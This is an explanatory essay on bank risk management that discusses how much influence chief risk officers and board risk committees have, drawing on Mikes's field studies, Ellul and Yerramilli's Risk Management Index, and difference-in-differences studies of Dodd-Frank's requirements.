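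Suppose a business earns $100 million and uses $1 billion of economic capital, for which the bank charges 8%, or $80 million. Its profit after the charge is $20 million. If the risk department raises its capital estimate to $1.2 billion, the charge rises to $96 million and the profit falls to $4 million, although the business has not changed.

Changing how a bank allocates capital can cause conflict. In the mid-1990s, Fraser's economic capital team decided that some businesses were taking more risk than their past results showed, and proposed a new allocation method. The fastest-growing and most profitable business objected that its new allocation was unacceptably high. Its experts criticized the method as unusual and accused the head of the team of a vendetta. The dispute lasted two years, and he and his team eventually left the bank.

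Fraser later appointed a group risk director, who hired a new head of economic capital from the business that had won. A steering group that included the most powerful businesses worked out another method, which all its members approved in November 2002. The new method raised every division's allocation but did not change any of them radically.

Mikes counts this as a success for the risk department, since the businesses now accepted its right to allocate capital. But a director worried about the fastest-growing business might disagree, because the risk managers who had singled out that business were gone and their successors had agreed on a method its managers could tolerate.

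Because they concentrated on measurement, risk officers had little say over strategy. Fraser's planning department kept them out of the main strategic decisions. Bank A's CRO did not think it was his job to discuss with the board scenarios in which the economy changed sharply. Banks A and B both suffered significant losses in the financial crisis. Bank B's director of risk methodologies said afterwards that people there had not been imaginative enough about what could go wrong, but that it was "not my job" to suggest the bank pull back.

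Bank C is a partial exception. Its CRO relied heavily on models, but during the crisis he also wanted a list every morning of the nine positions that could each lose the bank half a billion in a quarter. The official checks took too long, so he accepted that some figures might be wrong. The list helped him take part in the board's discussions, and by 2010 many people considered him a likely future chief executive. He also sat on the bank's executive board, so his rank may explain as much of his influence as the list does.

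### Banks that use models to start an argument

At Goethebank the CRO had only about 30 staff at headquarters, compared with 1,430 in the credit department, but he set the agenda for the executive board's monthly risk meeting. He and two other senior risk officers regularly discussed the greatest dangers to the bank and reported on them to the board. In the group's insurance business, 15 to 30 minutes of a risk meeting typically went to the numbers and 45 to 90 minutes to special topics that couldn't be quantified.

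Bank D's CRO saw his job as questioning businesses that were eager to grow. If a unit's market share suddenly went from 7% to 30%, he wanted to know why. Bank E made loans of close to $1 billion, any of which could destroy the bank, and its risk officers had to approve every deal. Its chief credit officer held long meetings with the people who brought in loans, partly to learn when enthusiasm for a deal was likely to impair their judgment.

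Bank E's deputy CRO described turning down an American sugar company with healthy accounts because its business depended on government subsidies. The subsidies ended and the company failed. Colleagues had grumbled about the refusal, and nobody congratulated the deputy CRO when it proved right. The case is a good example of using judgment to spot a risk that the accounts didn't show. But the deputy CRO chose it as one of the best lending decisions of their career, and people are less likely to recall suspicious-looking loans that would have been fine.

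Scepticism about models can also delay action on real risks, as it did at Goethebank in 2002. The bank's economic capital team noticed that the insurance business's share portfolio was getting riskier. Top management treated economic capital figures only as rough guides, and the bank took corrective action only after the losses had reached the accounts. The head of the team then proposed making economic capital central to how the bank monitored performance. The department that ran the management accounts objected, the senior risk officers did not support him, and he left. Risk managers at both Fraser and Goethebank lost their jobs or gave them up after a stronger department resisted a technically serious warning.

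Mikes attributes the sceptics' influence largely to the way they worked, but their circumstances also helped. Goethebank had recently lost money through strategic mistakes, so its executives were more willing than usual to listen. Bank D's officers gained a bigger role in planning when the crisis made capital scarce, but they expected that role to shrink again. Bank E's officers could refuse a loan, a power close to the veto that Walker discussed, so business heads had reason to put up with their naive questions. These officers thought that risk officers elsewhere had less influence because they lacked this power.

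When risk managers gain influence during a crisis, it may come too late. A senior risk officer at Bank D described "condition creep", in which terms that nobody would have accepted two years earlier become normal because money is plentiful and lenders are keen. The officer said it was very hard for risk managers to be the first to call for a retreat. This is a particular problem for a CRO who relies on judgment, because executives can answer that their own judgment differs and point to several profitable years. A CRO with a limit based on a model can at least hold executives to that limit.

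None of this shows which kind of bank lost less money. Mikes reports significant losses at Banks A and B but gives no figures to compare them with Goethebank and Banks D and E. Because the banks' names are invented, other researchers can't look up their results.

### Helping the business and policing it

Mikes's earlier paper, *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, asks in its subtitle whether CROs are compliance champions or business partners. Business managers have little reason to consult a risk officer who only looks for violations, so they will bring deals late and disclose only what the form requires. A risk officer who helps them design a deal learns about it while it can still be changed.

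A risk officer who helps the business with its deals may start to see risks as the business does. After weeks of work on a deal, the officer may find it hard to recommend rejecting it, just as a CRO who voted for a loan may find it hard to criticise it later. The prospect of higher pay can have the same effect. Trading and lending usually pay better than risk management, and a head of trading can offer a cooperative risk manager a job without mentioning the trades that manager approved.

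Kaplan and Mikes make the best case for partnership in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, arguing that good risk management adds value by allowing firms to take on riskier projects and strategies. A business head who believes this has a reason to welcome the CRO. But the argument also gives the bank a reason to value a CRO for the projects that go ahead, and a captured CRO would do well on that measure. Kaplan and Mikes do recognise that risk managers have to overcome severe individual and organisational biases.

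Lloyds's 150 job cuts in a risk department described as a "blocker" suggest that risk managers can endanger their careers by policing the business. Some observers thought Lloyds was making risk managers subordinate to the business again, while others were more sympathetic to the bank. Outsiders could not judge whether the department had been obstructive or right without knowing which plans it had blocked.

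*Navigating institutional complexity* (Palermo, 2017) describes the underlying conflict as one between opportunity and precaution, two incompatible ideas of what a financial institution is for. People trying to improve how their firms handle risk have to work with both. A reorganisation can change who deals with the conflict, but someone still has to decide whether a particular loan is worth making.

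Observers can detect a bypassed CRO more easily than a captured one, because a bypassed CRO is absent from meetings and learns of deals late. A captured CRO attends every meeting, and the business listens because the advice rarely conflicts with what it wants. Saxon's risk managers may have been both influential and independent, but the use of their tools is also consistent with capture. Bank E's refusal of the sugar loan is better evidence of independence, since the business wanted the deal.

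### What staff learn from their own managers

Most decisions about risk never reach the CRO. They depend on what bank staff call risk culture, the shared habits and assumptions that shape which risks people consider acceptable and whether they speak up about them. After the crisis, Michael Power, the critic of risk appetite statements, studied risk culture in British banks and insurers with Simon Ashby and Tommaso Palermo.

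Researchers found that some firms tried to change their culture through formal programmes of training, measures and documents, while others relied more on everyday contact between risk staff and the business. People tended to praise the informal approach, but the formal one was more visible, probably because a firm can show a programme to its supervisor, whereas informal conversations leave no record. The researchers wondered how much of what they saw was the firms' own culture and how much was a response to regulators.

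According to LSE's *Influencing risk culture change processes in financial institutions*, the Financial Stability Board cited the work in 2014 in guidance meant to help supervisors assess risk culture. Supervisors who follow such guidance have to be careful, because a firm that knows they are looking for evidence of good culture will produce some, even if its culture is poor.

Elizabeth Sheedy, a risk researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, and Barbara Griffin, a psychologist, surveyed many employees of large Australian and Canadian banks. They asked about formal arrangements such as policies and training, the culture around them, and how people behaved. Staff who thought well of the formal arrangements also tended to report a better culture and better behaviour. But culture varied between business units of the same bank, even though they shared a board, a CRO and a rulebook.

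This suggests an employee's own manager matters a great deal. If a branch manager praises the top seller and never asks how the sales were made, staff will learn more from that than from the bank's policy. But the surveys don't support dropping the policy. Good formal arrangements and good local culture went together, and each may strengthen the other. The same employees rated both the culture and the behaviour, so someone who disliked the job might have marked down both.

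Senior staff viewed the culture more favourably than junior staff did. A CRO or director who asks only executives how well the bank handles risk is therefore likely to get too positive an answer.

### Risk staff inside business units

Some banks have tried to get risk managers closer to decisions by placing them in the business units. Bankers call this the "1.5 line of defence" because these staff sit between the businesses that take risks and the independent department that checks them. *Risk management overhauls juggle speed and independence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that some banks think this arrangement lets them respond faster, while supervisors are divided over it.

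A risk manager who sits beside the traders can act sooner than one in a central office. At the invented bank, a central risk manager may learn from the next day's report that the bond traders have passed their $4 billion warning. A risk manager who sits with them can ask about the purchase before they make it. That person also knows the business better and is likely to hear about problems that appear in no report. Central risk managers often deal with the results of decisions made months or years earlier.

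The main objection to embedded risk managers is that they may report to the head of trading, who would also set their bonuses. This would partly restore the reporting lines that were common before the crisis, and the OCC's heightened standards would not count these managers as independent risk management.

JPMorgan's private bank tried a compromise in which embedded risk managers reported to both the business and a central risk department. The central department gives a risk manager someone to turn to when the traders are unhappy. How well this works still depends on which boss has more say over the manager's pay and promotion, and on whether the manager hopes to become a trader.

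Banks can have both kinds of risk manager, with embedded staff giving early advice and a separate department setting limits and judging the finished deal. This costs more because two people look at the same trade. A bank under pressure to save money may instead move, say, 50 people from the central department into its businesses and report that the number of risk staff is unchanged, although those 50 now work for the people they used to check.

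## Studies linking powerful risk officers to lower bank risk

Economists have tried to test whether banks that listened to their risk officers lost less money, which interviews with the officers could not show. They scored banks on the standing of their risk officers, using documents the banks must publish, and compared the scores with later losses. The best-known study, by Andrew Ellul of Indiana University and Vijay Yerramilli of the University of Houston, found that American banks with stronger risk functions lost less on their worst days. The size of the effect depends heavily on how they measured it.

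### Turning six measures into one score

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012, published in the Journal of Finance in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli built a Risk Management Index. Of the 100 largest bank holding companies at the end of 2007, they kept the 72 with publicly traded shares, because these file annual reports and pay statements with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The 72 held 78% of the US banking system's assets. For each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers recorded four facts about the chief risk officer and two about the board committee that oversees risk.

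| Component | What it measures | 1994 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRO present | Whether one officer is responsible for risk across the company | 40.0% of banks | 100% |
| CRO executive | Whether that person is an executive officer | 28.9% | 64.5% |
| CRO top five | Whether that person is among the five best-paid executives | 11.1% | 43.5% |
| CRO centrality | The CRO's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 19.9% on average | 30.5% |
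| Risk committee experience | Whether at least one independent director on the committee has worked in banking or finance | 31.1% of banks | 56.5% |
| Active risk committee | Whether the committee met more often than the average that year | 43.9% across all years | |

Some of these figures involve guesswork. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit officer or chief compliance officer as a CRO if the job covered the whole company. Banks disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and most CROs were not among them. In those cases, the researchers took the fifth-best-paid executive's pay as a share of the chief executive's and subtracted one percentage point. If a bank had no CRO, they used the chief financial officer's pay where they could. At most banks, "CRO centrality" is therefore based on somebody else's pay. Ellul and Yerramilli argue that these substitutions overstate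 the standing of weak CROs and make an effect harder to find. Their results became stronger when they gave banks without a CRO a score of zero instead.

They combined the six measures through principal component analysis, a method for summarising several related measures in one number. The index is a weighted sum:

RMI = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Each x is one of the measures and each w is its weight. The method uses the correlations between the measures to find the single pattern that accounts for the most variation among banks. The weights are the eigenvector of the correlation matrix with the largest eigenvalue.

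Suppose there were only three measures: executive rank and high pay, which have a correlation of 0.6, and the frequency of committee meetings, which is unrelated to both. The method would give rank and pay equal weights of about 0.71 and meetings a weight of zero. Meetings would get no weight even if they prevented losses, because the method does not use data on losses. An advantage of leaving losses out is that researchers cannot adjust the weights to get the result they want.

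Wells Fargo had the highest average score for 2005 and 2006, at 1.27. The lowest, 0.14, belonged to Corus Bankshares, a Chicago company whose bank failed in 2009 after lending heavily to condominium developers. Citigroup, which needed a government rescue, scored 0.48, well below the average of about 0.67. These cases fit the theory, but the later scandal over unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo and the 2012 trading losses at JPMorgan, which scored 1.18, fit it less well.

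### Losses in 2007 and 2008

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 with its results in the two crisis years. They adjusted for each bank's 2006 size, profitability, capital, deposits, loans and bad loans. Their main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about a dozen days).

The table shows the differences associated with a score one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, and here it is about 0.28. The average bank's score rose by nearly that much between 1994 and 2009.

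| Outcome in 2007 and 2008 | Difference for a score one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Tail risk | 10.6% lower |
| Bad loans | Lower by about 0.5% of assets |
| Profit as a share of assets | 89% higher |
| Annual return on the shares | About 9 percentage points higher |
| Holdings of private mortgage securities | No clear difference |
| Derivatives held for trading | No clear difference |

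The profit figure looks so large mainly because average profits were very low in those years. Ellul and Yerramilli urged caution about the sizes of the estimates, because a comparison of banks over two years cannot adjust for every difference between them.

The result for mortgage securities gives the theory little support. These securities caused most of the early losses, so banks with strong CROs should have held fewer of them. High-scoring banks did hold fewer in a simple version of the test, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance once the test allowed for the possibility that the largest banks held disproportionately large amounts. With about 70 banks, it is hard to separate the effect of a CRO from the effect of bank size.

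### Results from 1995 to 2010

The longer comparison used this equation:

Tail riskⱼ,ₜ = α + β × RMIⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + γ × controlsⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + fixed effects + error

Here j is the bank and t is the year. The equation relates a bank's tail risk to its score in the previous year, and β is the change in tail risk when the score rises by one. The controls include those used for the crisis years, plus short-term borrowing, past share returns and the share of income from activities other than lending. Some versions add derivatives, large mergers, ownership by institutional investors, and how strongly the chief executive's pay rewards risk.

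Fixed effects account for differences that the control variables miss. Year fixed effects remove anything that affected all banks at once, such as a market crash. Bank fixed effects remove each bank's permanent features, such as a culture that has always been cautious, so that only changes within the same bank over time are compared.

Ellul and Yerramilli estimated β at −0.009 when comparing different banks, so a score one standard deviation higher went with 5.4% lower tail risk. They estimated −0.022, or 13.2% lower tail risk, when comparing each bank with itself over time. Both estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong less than one time in twenty.

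The average tail risk was 4.7%, meaning that a bank with a market value of $10 billion would lose an average of $470 million on its worst days. A one-standard-deviation improvement would reduce that loss to about $445 million on the smaller estimate and $408 million on the larger, which is a useful reduction but not enough to have saved Lehman.

The result also depends on the statistical controls. Without them, the correlation between the index and the next year's tail risk was only −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Large banks tended to have both higher scores and more tail risk, which could hide a real benefit. The evidence for that benefit therefore depends on whether the study adjusted for size correctly.

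The 13.2% figure is in principle more persuasive because it compares each bank with itself, but it is also less stable. The researchers recalculated the index weights every year, so a bank's score could change even if the bank did not. When the *Internet Appendix for “Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk”* (2012) repeats the test with one set of weights for the whole period, the within-bank estimate falls by half, to −0.011, and is no longer statistically significant. The same happens with a seven-part index that adds whether the main management-level risk committee reports to the board. The comparisons between different banks hold in both cases, and the within-bank result holds with two other measures of risk. Still, 13.2% looks more like an upper estimate than a typical one.

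Strong risk functions did not seem to cost banks money. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had profits about 16% higher relative to assets, and better share returns during the crisis. In other years the index had no clear relationship with share returns. Shareholders apparently neither penalized nor rewarded banks for having strong CROs in good times, which bears on the idea that they wanted the risk.

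### How the findings changed between drafts

Many people still cite Ellul and Yerramilli's July 2010 working paper, which has the same title as the published article but differs from it in more than its dates.

| | July 2010 working paper | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 74 | 72 |
| Years of risk data | 2000–2008 | 1995–2010 |
| Parts of the index | Five, without "CRO present" | Six |
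| Tail risk | Loss on the bank's shares on the worst 5% of days for the S&P 500 | Loss on the worst 5% of days for the bank's own shares |
| Fall in tail risk for a one-standard-deviation rise, same bank over time | 0.62 standard deviations | About 0.19 standard deviations |
| Clear differences in the crisis | Fewer mortgage securities, less derivatives trading, fewer bad loans, lower risk implied by option prices | Fewer bad loans, higher profits and share returns, lower tail risk |

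The estimated effect on tail risk therefore fell by about two-thirds, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the definition changed. The later version did not retain the mortgage finding, which was prominent in the working paper's summary. By contrast, the working paper had found no clear difference in profits or share returns during the crisis.

An earlier draft from January 2010, covering 75 banks, reported that a one-standard-deviation rise in the strength of risk controls was associated with a 34% fall in the overall volatility of a bank's shares. The relationship weakened when the researchers modelled risk and risk controls as influencing each other.

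Some of the revisions clearly improved the data. In the working paper, only 61.8% of observations showed a CRO, partly because banks did not have to disclose whether they had one, so the researchers left that item out. For the published article, they also contacted banks directly when the filings did not give this information. The share rose to 80.6%, even though the new period included years when CROs were rarer. They also stopped counting shares and options in the CRO's pay after a referee pointed out that an officer paid largely in these might not want to restrain risk-taking. Still, the main estimate changed so much between drafts that the direction of the effect deserves more confidence than its size.

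### The officer or the committee

The index combines measures of the CRO and the board committee, so it cannot show which of them matters. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore separately tested the CRO's relative pay and the committee's quality, measured by its experience and activity.

The committee was more clearly linked than the CRO's pay to lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns during the crisis, while the CRO's pay was more clearly linked to profits. Over the longer period, only the CRO's pay was linked to tail risk, but only weakly, and the link lost significance when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time.

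The researchers concluded that the full index measures something that neither part does alone. That is reasonable, since a CRO can do little if directors are inattentive, and even experienced directors need someone to tell them what the bank is doing. The pay measure may also have been too rough to detect an effect, because the researchers had to estimate much of it. Either way, the study supports strengthening the CRO and the committee together more strongly than it supports raising the CRO's rank and pay alone.

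### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful CRO and make safer loans, so the two would go together even if the CRO changed nothing. But a bank planning to take more risk may also hire a stronger CRO to manage it. Ellul and Yerramilli found some sign of this, as banks with lower capital ratios and more derivatives trading tended to have higher scores. If this were the main pattern, simple comparisons would understate how much CROs reduce risk.

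They used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to test whether unexpected losses lead banks to strengthen their risk controls. Banks with above-average tail risk in 1998 scored 0.075 lower over the next decade than others of similar size, and their scores rose no faster. This suggests that some banks have persistently weak risk functions, which makes comparisons between different banks hard to interpret. The within-bank estimate is therefore more important, but it depended on the choice of weights.

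Fixed effects cannot account for changes in a bank's attitude to risk. A new chief executive who wants less risk, for example, might promote the CRO and sell the riskiest loans in the same year. The researchers therefore needed something that would change a bank's score without affecting its risk in any other way. They used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size. Scores rose sharply around that time, perhaps because of the Russian crisis and a 1999 law that let banks combine with securities firms and insurers.

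The method, called instrumental variables, produced an estimate of −0.021 for 2001 to 2010, close to the original within-bank figure but significant only at the 10% level. The 1999 law may also have changed the business activities of banks of a certain size, and therefore their risk. Ellul and Yerramilli were confident that the other banks' scores were not separately connected with a bank's later risk in this way, but no statistical test can confirm this with a single instrument.

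Another check allowed a bank's risk to depend on its own risk in the previous two years. Its estimate of −0.097 implies that a one-standard-deviation rise would cut tail risk by more than half, which seems implausibly large for the effect of a promotion and a few more committee meetings. The method uses many older figures as instruments, and the test of their validity returned a perfect score. Econometricians often take such a score as a sign that there were too many instruments for the test to work.

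The researchers thought that strong risk functions restrain risk, but that changing attitudes also affect both the strength of a bank's risk function and how much risk it takes, and that the two effects are very difficult to separate. Their checks suggested only that changing attitudes could not explain the entire result.

### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

The Risk Management Index does not record whom the CRO reports to, although regulators have focused heavily on this. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested the effect of the reporting line directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They collected 2006 governance data on 372 banks listed in the United States, most of them much smaller than those in the index study. Only 49 had a CRO on the executive board.

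The researchers had information on reporting lines for 85 of the banks, mostly the larger ones. They compared these banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, and their profits over 2007 and 2008 as a share of the owners' capital. They controlled for size, capital, earlier returns, the mix of deposits and loans, and how varied each bank's business was.

Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the others. Most of the other features of risk governance they examined made no clear difference. They suggested that a chief executive who wants growth has interests that conflict with the CRO's, so the usual practice of having every executive answer to the chief executive does not suit banks.

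The usual signs of good governance did not predict better results, which suggests that these banks were not simply better governed in general. Banks with more independent boards did no better or even worse. Aebi and colleagues note similar findings abroad. Beltratti and Stulz studied 98 banks in several countries and found that those with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis. Erkens and colleagues found the same for more independent boards at 296 financial firms in 30 countries. These findings fit the view that boards and shareholders wanted the risk. If they did, it is harder to explain why banks benefited when the CRO reported directly to the board, unless hearing from the CRO changed what the directors wanted.

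The study also probably included few banks whose risk officers reported directly to the board in 2006, since such reporting was still rare in the FSB's 2013 review. A handful of unusual banks could therefore have produced the result. The researchers measured governance before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused the reporting lines. But they acknowledged that some unmeasured feature of the banks could explain both the reporting lines and the result, and that they had no valid instrumental variable to rule this out. The finding also supports the dual reporting line in Regulation YY only indirectly.

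### Loan defaults and banks in other countries

Share prices reflect investors' fears as well as a bank's decisions. *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) examines lending decisions more directly, through the quality of subprime mortgages that lenders made in order to sell. A lender that sells a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay, so these mortgages are a good place to look for the effects of effective risk management.

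Ellul and Yerramilli report that lenders with relatively powerful risk managers had lower default rates on their mortgages. They measured power by the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives. But elsewhere they describe a similar measure in the same study as capturing the power of the chief financial officer. If the pay belonged to a finance chief who also oversaw risk, the result is weaker evidence about independent CROs.

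The main finding of Keys and colleagues was that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. They suggested that weaker market discipline might explain this. If so, outside supervision was a poor substitute for a lender's own checks in this market.

In *The Influence of Risk Governance on Risk Outcomes*, Lingel and Sheedy (2012) extended this research to large listed banks from several countries. They also found that banks with stronger risk governance had lower risk, which makes it less likely that the American result was peculiar to American banks. But these banks went through the same global crisis, so the result may not hold in other periods.

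### Power seen from outside

All these studies rely on what outsiders can see, and a CRO's rank, pay and reporting line are imperfect signs of influence. Lehman would have received credit for having a CRO even though its executives overruled her. The measures also can't distinguish an independent CRO from a captured one, who may be just as well paid and have a risk committee that meets every month.

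The sharpest differences between banks also come from a single episode, the collapse in American housing in 2007 and 2008, so the banks' results are not independent tests. The features that helped then might not help in a crisis caused by rising interest rates or a run by depositors. Ellul and Yerramilli found lower tail risk over a longer period, which is some further support, but that period included the crisis, and they reported that their results tended to be stronger in the crisis years.

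Their study will be difficult to repeat on newer data. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a CRO, so one of the six measures no longer distinguished between them, and later rules made large banks more alike in other ways. Those rules allow a different kind of test, because they forced some banks to strengthen their risk functions. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, uses the rules in this way.

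## Whether requiring risk officers and committees reduced risk

Most of the banks that Ellul and Yerramilli studied had chosen their risk functions, but regulators need to know what happens when a bank has to appoint a CRO it did not want. The Dodd-Frank rules required some banks to add a CRO and a risk committee, while others already had both. On most measures, risk did not fall more at the banks that had to add them than at the banks that already had them.

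### The selection problem

Suppose that CROs have no effect on losses, and that in a crisis 50 cautious banks lose 3% each and 50 reckless banks lose 6% each. Cautious executives like having a strong CRO, so 40 of the cautious banks have one, but only 10 of the reckless banks do. A study would find that banks with strong CROs lost 3.6% on average, a third less than the 5.4% lost by the rest, but a law requiring every bank to have a strong CRO would not reduce losses.

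Comparisons between banks with and without risk officers and committees are subject to what economists call selection, because the banks chose which group to be in. Researchers can adjust for size, capital and past losses, but no accounting figure fully measures how cautious a bank's executives are.

Even if CROs reduce losses at some banks, requiring other banks to appoint them might not have the same effect. A CRO may prevent losses at a cautious bank because the executives there listen, but executives at a reckless bank could appoint one and ignore the reports.

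### Banks that the law forced to change

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 publicly traded American banking companies from 2005 to 2015. It focused on companies that were above the size thresholds both when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 and when regulators checked their size in 2014. Of the 52 with at least $10 billion of assets, 38 already had a board risk committee in 2010 and 14 did not. Of the 23 with at least $50 billion, 19 had a CRO and four did not. The study counted someone as a CRO only if their title contained the word "risk".

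Their main measure of risk was volatility, the standard deviation of a bank's daily share returns. Volatility fell at the banks that had to change, but it fell almost everywhere once the financial crisis ended. So the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at these banks with the change at banks that already complied. They left out the years between the law's passage and each bank's compliance.

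| | Average volatility before | Average volatility after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already had a risk committee | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 |
| Had to add a risk committee | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 |
| Already had a CRO | 3.2% | 1.7% | −1.5 |
| Had to add a CRO | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 |

Volatility fell by 0.4 points less at banks that had to add a committee than at banks that did not, and by 0.3 points less at banks that had to add a CRO than at banks that did not. If the requirements had reduced risk, volatility should have fallen by more at the banks that had to make these changes. Neither difference was statistically significant.

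After adjusting for differences between the banks, Balasubramanyan and colleagues estimated that adding a committee raised volatility by 0.1 points. When they counted only committees that were separate from other committees, had an independent chair and met quarterly, they estimated a fall of 0.1 points. Both figures could easily be due to chance.

The adjusted estimate for CROs was a statistically significant rise in volatility of 0.4 points, or 23% of the median bank's volatility. But it is based on four banks that had no CRO before the law, and it disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Difference-in-differences assumes that volatility at these banks and at those that already had a CRO would have moved in parallel without the law. Banks that already had a CRO became more volatile in the crisis, so their volatility had further to fall afterwards, which makes the other four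 look worse by comparison.

One measure of risk did improve. The researchers used a Moody's model to estimate each bank's chance of defaulting within a year, which was about 0.4% at the median bank. It fell by 0.22 percentage points more at banks that had to adopt a committee meeting the three requirements than at other banks. The researchers conclude that this improvement disappears when the crisis years are excluded, but their results without those years still show a significant extra fall of about 0.24 points at banks that had to adopt a committee of any kind.

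The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), again found no evidence that the requirements affected risk. It extended the data to 2018, added bad loans as a fifth measure of risk and ran 120 versions of the test. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reported that 3% of these showed a significant fall in risk, 14% a significant rise and 83% neither. Chance alone would produce about as many falls. There were more rises than chance would suggest, but the tests reuse the same few banks, so a false result in one tends to appear in others.

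### How large an effect could hide

The 2019 paper found no significant effect, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Its rounded figures imply that adding a committee could have lowered volatility by up to about 9% of the median or raised it by up to about 20%. For committees that met the three requirements, the range runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 9%.

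The data cannot rule out that tail risk fell by about 8% after a bank added any risk committee, or by more than 20% after it added one that met the requirements. Adding a committee differs from scoring higher on Ellul and Yerramilli's index, but the smaller of their two main estimates, a 5.4% fall, is consistent with both sets of results.

The CRO estimates are even less informative because the law changed only four banks. With so few, standard significance tests tend to overstate certainty, and a single merger or bad year at one bank could shift the result. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether requiring a CRO raised or lowered risk.

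### Banks on either side of $10 billion

Balasubramanyan and colleagues also used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. A bank with $10.5 billion of assets should closely resemble one with $9.5 billion, except that only the larger one had to have a risk committee. If committees reduce risk, average risk should drop abruptly at $10 billion.

One study of the years after 2010 compared banks on either side of the asset threshold at which a risk committee became mandatory. The banks above the threshold had up to $17 billion in assets and had to add a committee, while those below it had at least $3 billion and had not chosen to add one. The study found no abrupt drop in risk at the threshold.

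This comparison has even less power to detect an effect, because it uses only about 70 annual observations and a $3 billion bank is not much like a $17 billion one. For committees that met the three requirements, even a 40% fall in volatility is within the margin of error. Other Dodd-Frank rules also applied above $10 billion, including company-run stress tests and a cap on debit card fees, so a clear drop in volatility would have had several possible causes.

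The method was unusable at $50 billion because only two suitable banks had between $30 billion and $50 billion of assets, and only one had between $50 billion and $70 billion.

### More derivatives at banks with CROs

Some researchers think that appointing CROs made banks take more risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010 to learn why banks bought so many new and complex derivatives after regulators had tried to restrain them.

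Banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. These are private contracts, so a bank can lose money if the other party fails to pay, and may struggle to exit a contract at a fair price. Banks with a CRO were not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and simpler. This makes it less likely that these banks were just more active in every kind of derivative.

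One of the two reasons the researchers proposed was that risk managers' aims had changed. Risk managers lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, when few executives feared a catastrophe, and responded by promising to raise profits for a given amount of risk. On this view, a bank that stayed well within its limits was wasting capacity that could earn money for shareholders. Newswise reported Pernell's view that CROs saw derivatives as tools for raising risk to the maximum allowed. Fraser Bank, one of the banks Mikes studied, had a similar outlook, since it based bonuses on profit after a charge for risk.

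The other reason was that desk managers relaxed once a specialist was responsible. Psychologists call people's tendency to behave worse after doing something good "moral licensing", and the researchers extended the idea to organisations. Before a bank has a CRO, the head of a trading desk may turn down a doubtful contract because nobody else will catch the mistake. After the appointment, the same manager may approve it, assuming that the risk department will object if necessary. If the CRO lacks the information or authority to object, the bank has fewer checks than it had before the appointment.

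Both explanations are plausible, but data on derivatives holdings cannot show what a desk manager was thinking. Selection is also a problem, because a bank that plans to expand in complex derivatives has a good reason to hire a CRO first. Pernell argues that new laws in the early 2000s prompted many of the appointments, which would weaken this objection. But each bank decided how to respond to those laws, and those with ambitious trading plans may have responded first.

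Larger derivatives holdings don't necessarily mean larger losses. Many banks use interest rate swaps to reduce risk, for example when they have made fixed-rate loans and their own borrowing costs may rise. Pernell raised the puzzle of Canada, where many banks appointed CROs before the crisis but got into much less trouble with derivatives.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant change in derivatives trading at the four banks that had to add a CRO. That is too few banks to contradict the earlier study, and after 2010 regulators were watching derivatives much more closely.

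### Committees that banks chose for themselves

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, compared banks that set up risk committees voluntarily with banks that did so because of Dodd-Frank. They used data from 2003 to 2018 and counted any committee formed before 2010 as voluntary. Risk did not fall at the banks that were required to add a committee. Banks that had chosen to set one up had lower tail risk but higher everyday volatility.

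Committee members' experience also seemed to matter. Directors counted as risk experts if they had served on another company's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or had a relevant master's degree. At banks with voluntary committees, an increase in the share of experts from none to half was associated with a drop in bad loans of 0.25% of assets, when the average for banks with committees was about 0.5%. At banks required to have a committee, having more experts was not associated with fewer bad loans, and banks with more experts wrote off more loans.

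The researchers think that banks mostly set up committees when they need them. Directors can judge a simple lender from its accounts, but a bank that trades derivatives relies on complicated estimates that need checking. In 2006, large banks with complex businesses and relatively little capital were the most likely to have a committee. If the researchers are right, the law mainly affected banks that had little to gain from one. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) gives the same possible explanation for the threshold study's results.

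This does not remove the selection problem, because a board that sets up a committee and recruits experts may also be taking risk more seriously in other ways. The results for the crisis also provide little evidence that committees in general reduced risk. Of the 61 banks with more than $10 billion of assets in 2006, the 24 with a committee had neither lower risk nor fewer bad loans than the others in 2007 and 2008.

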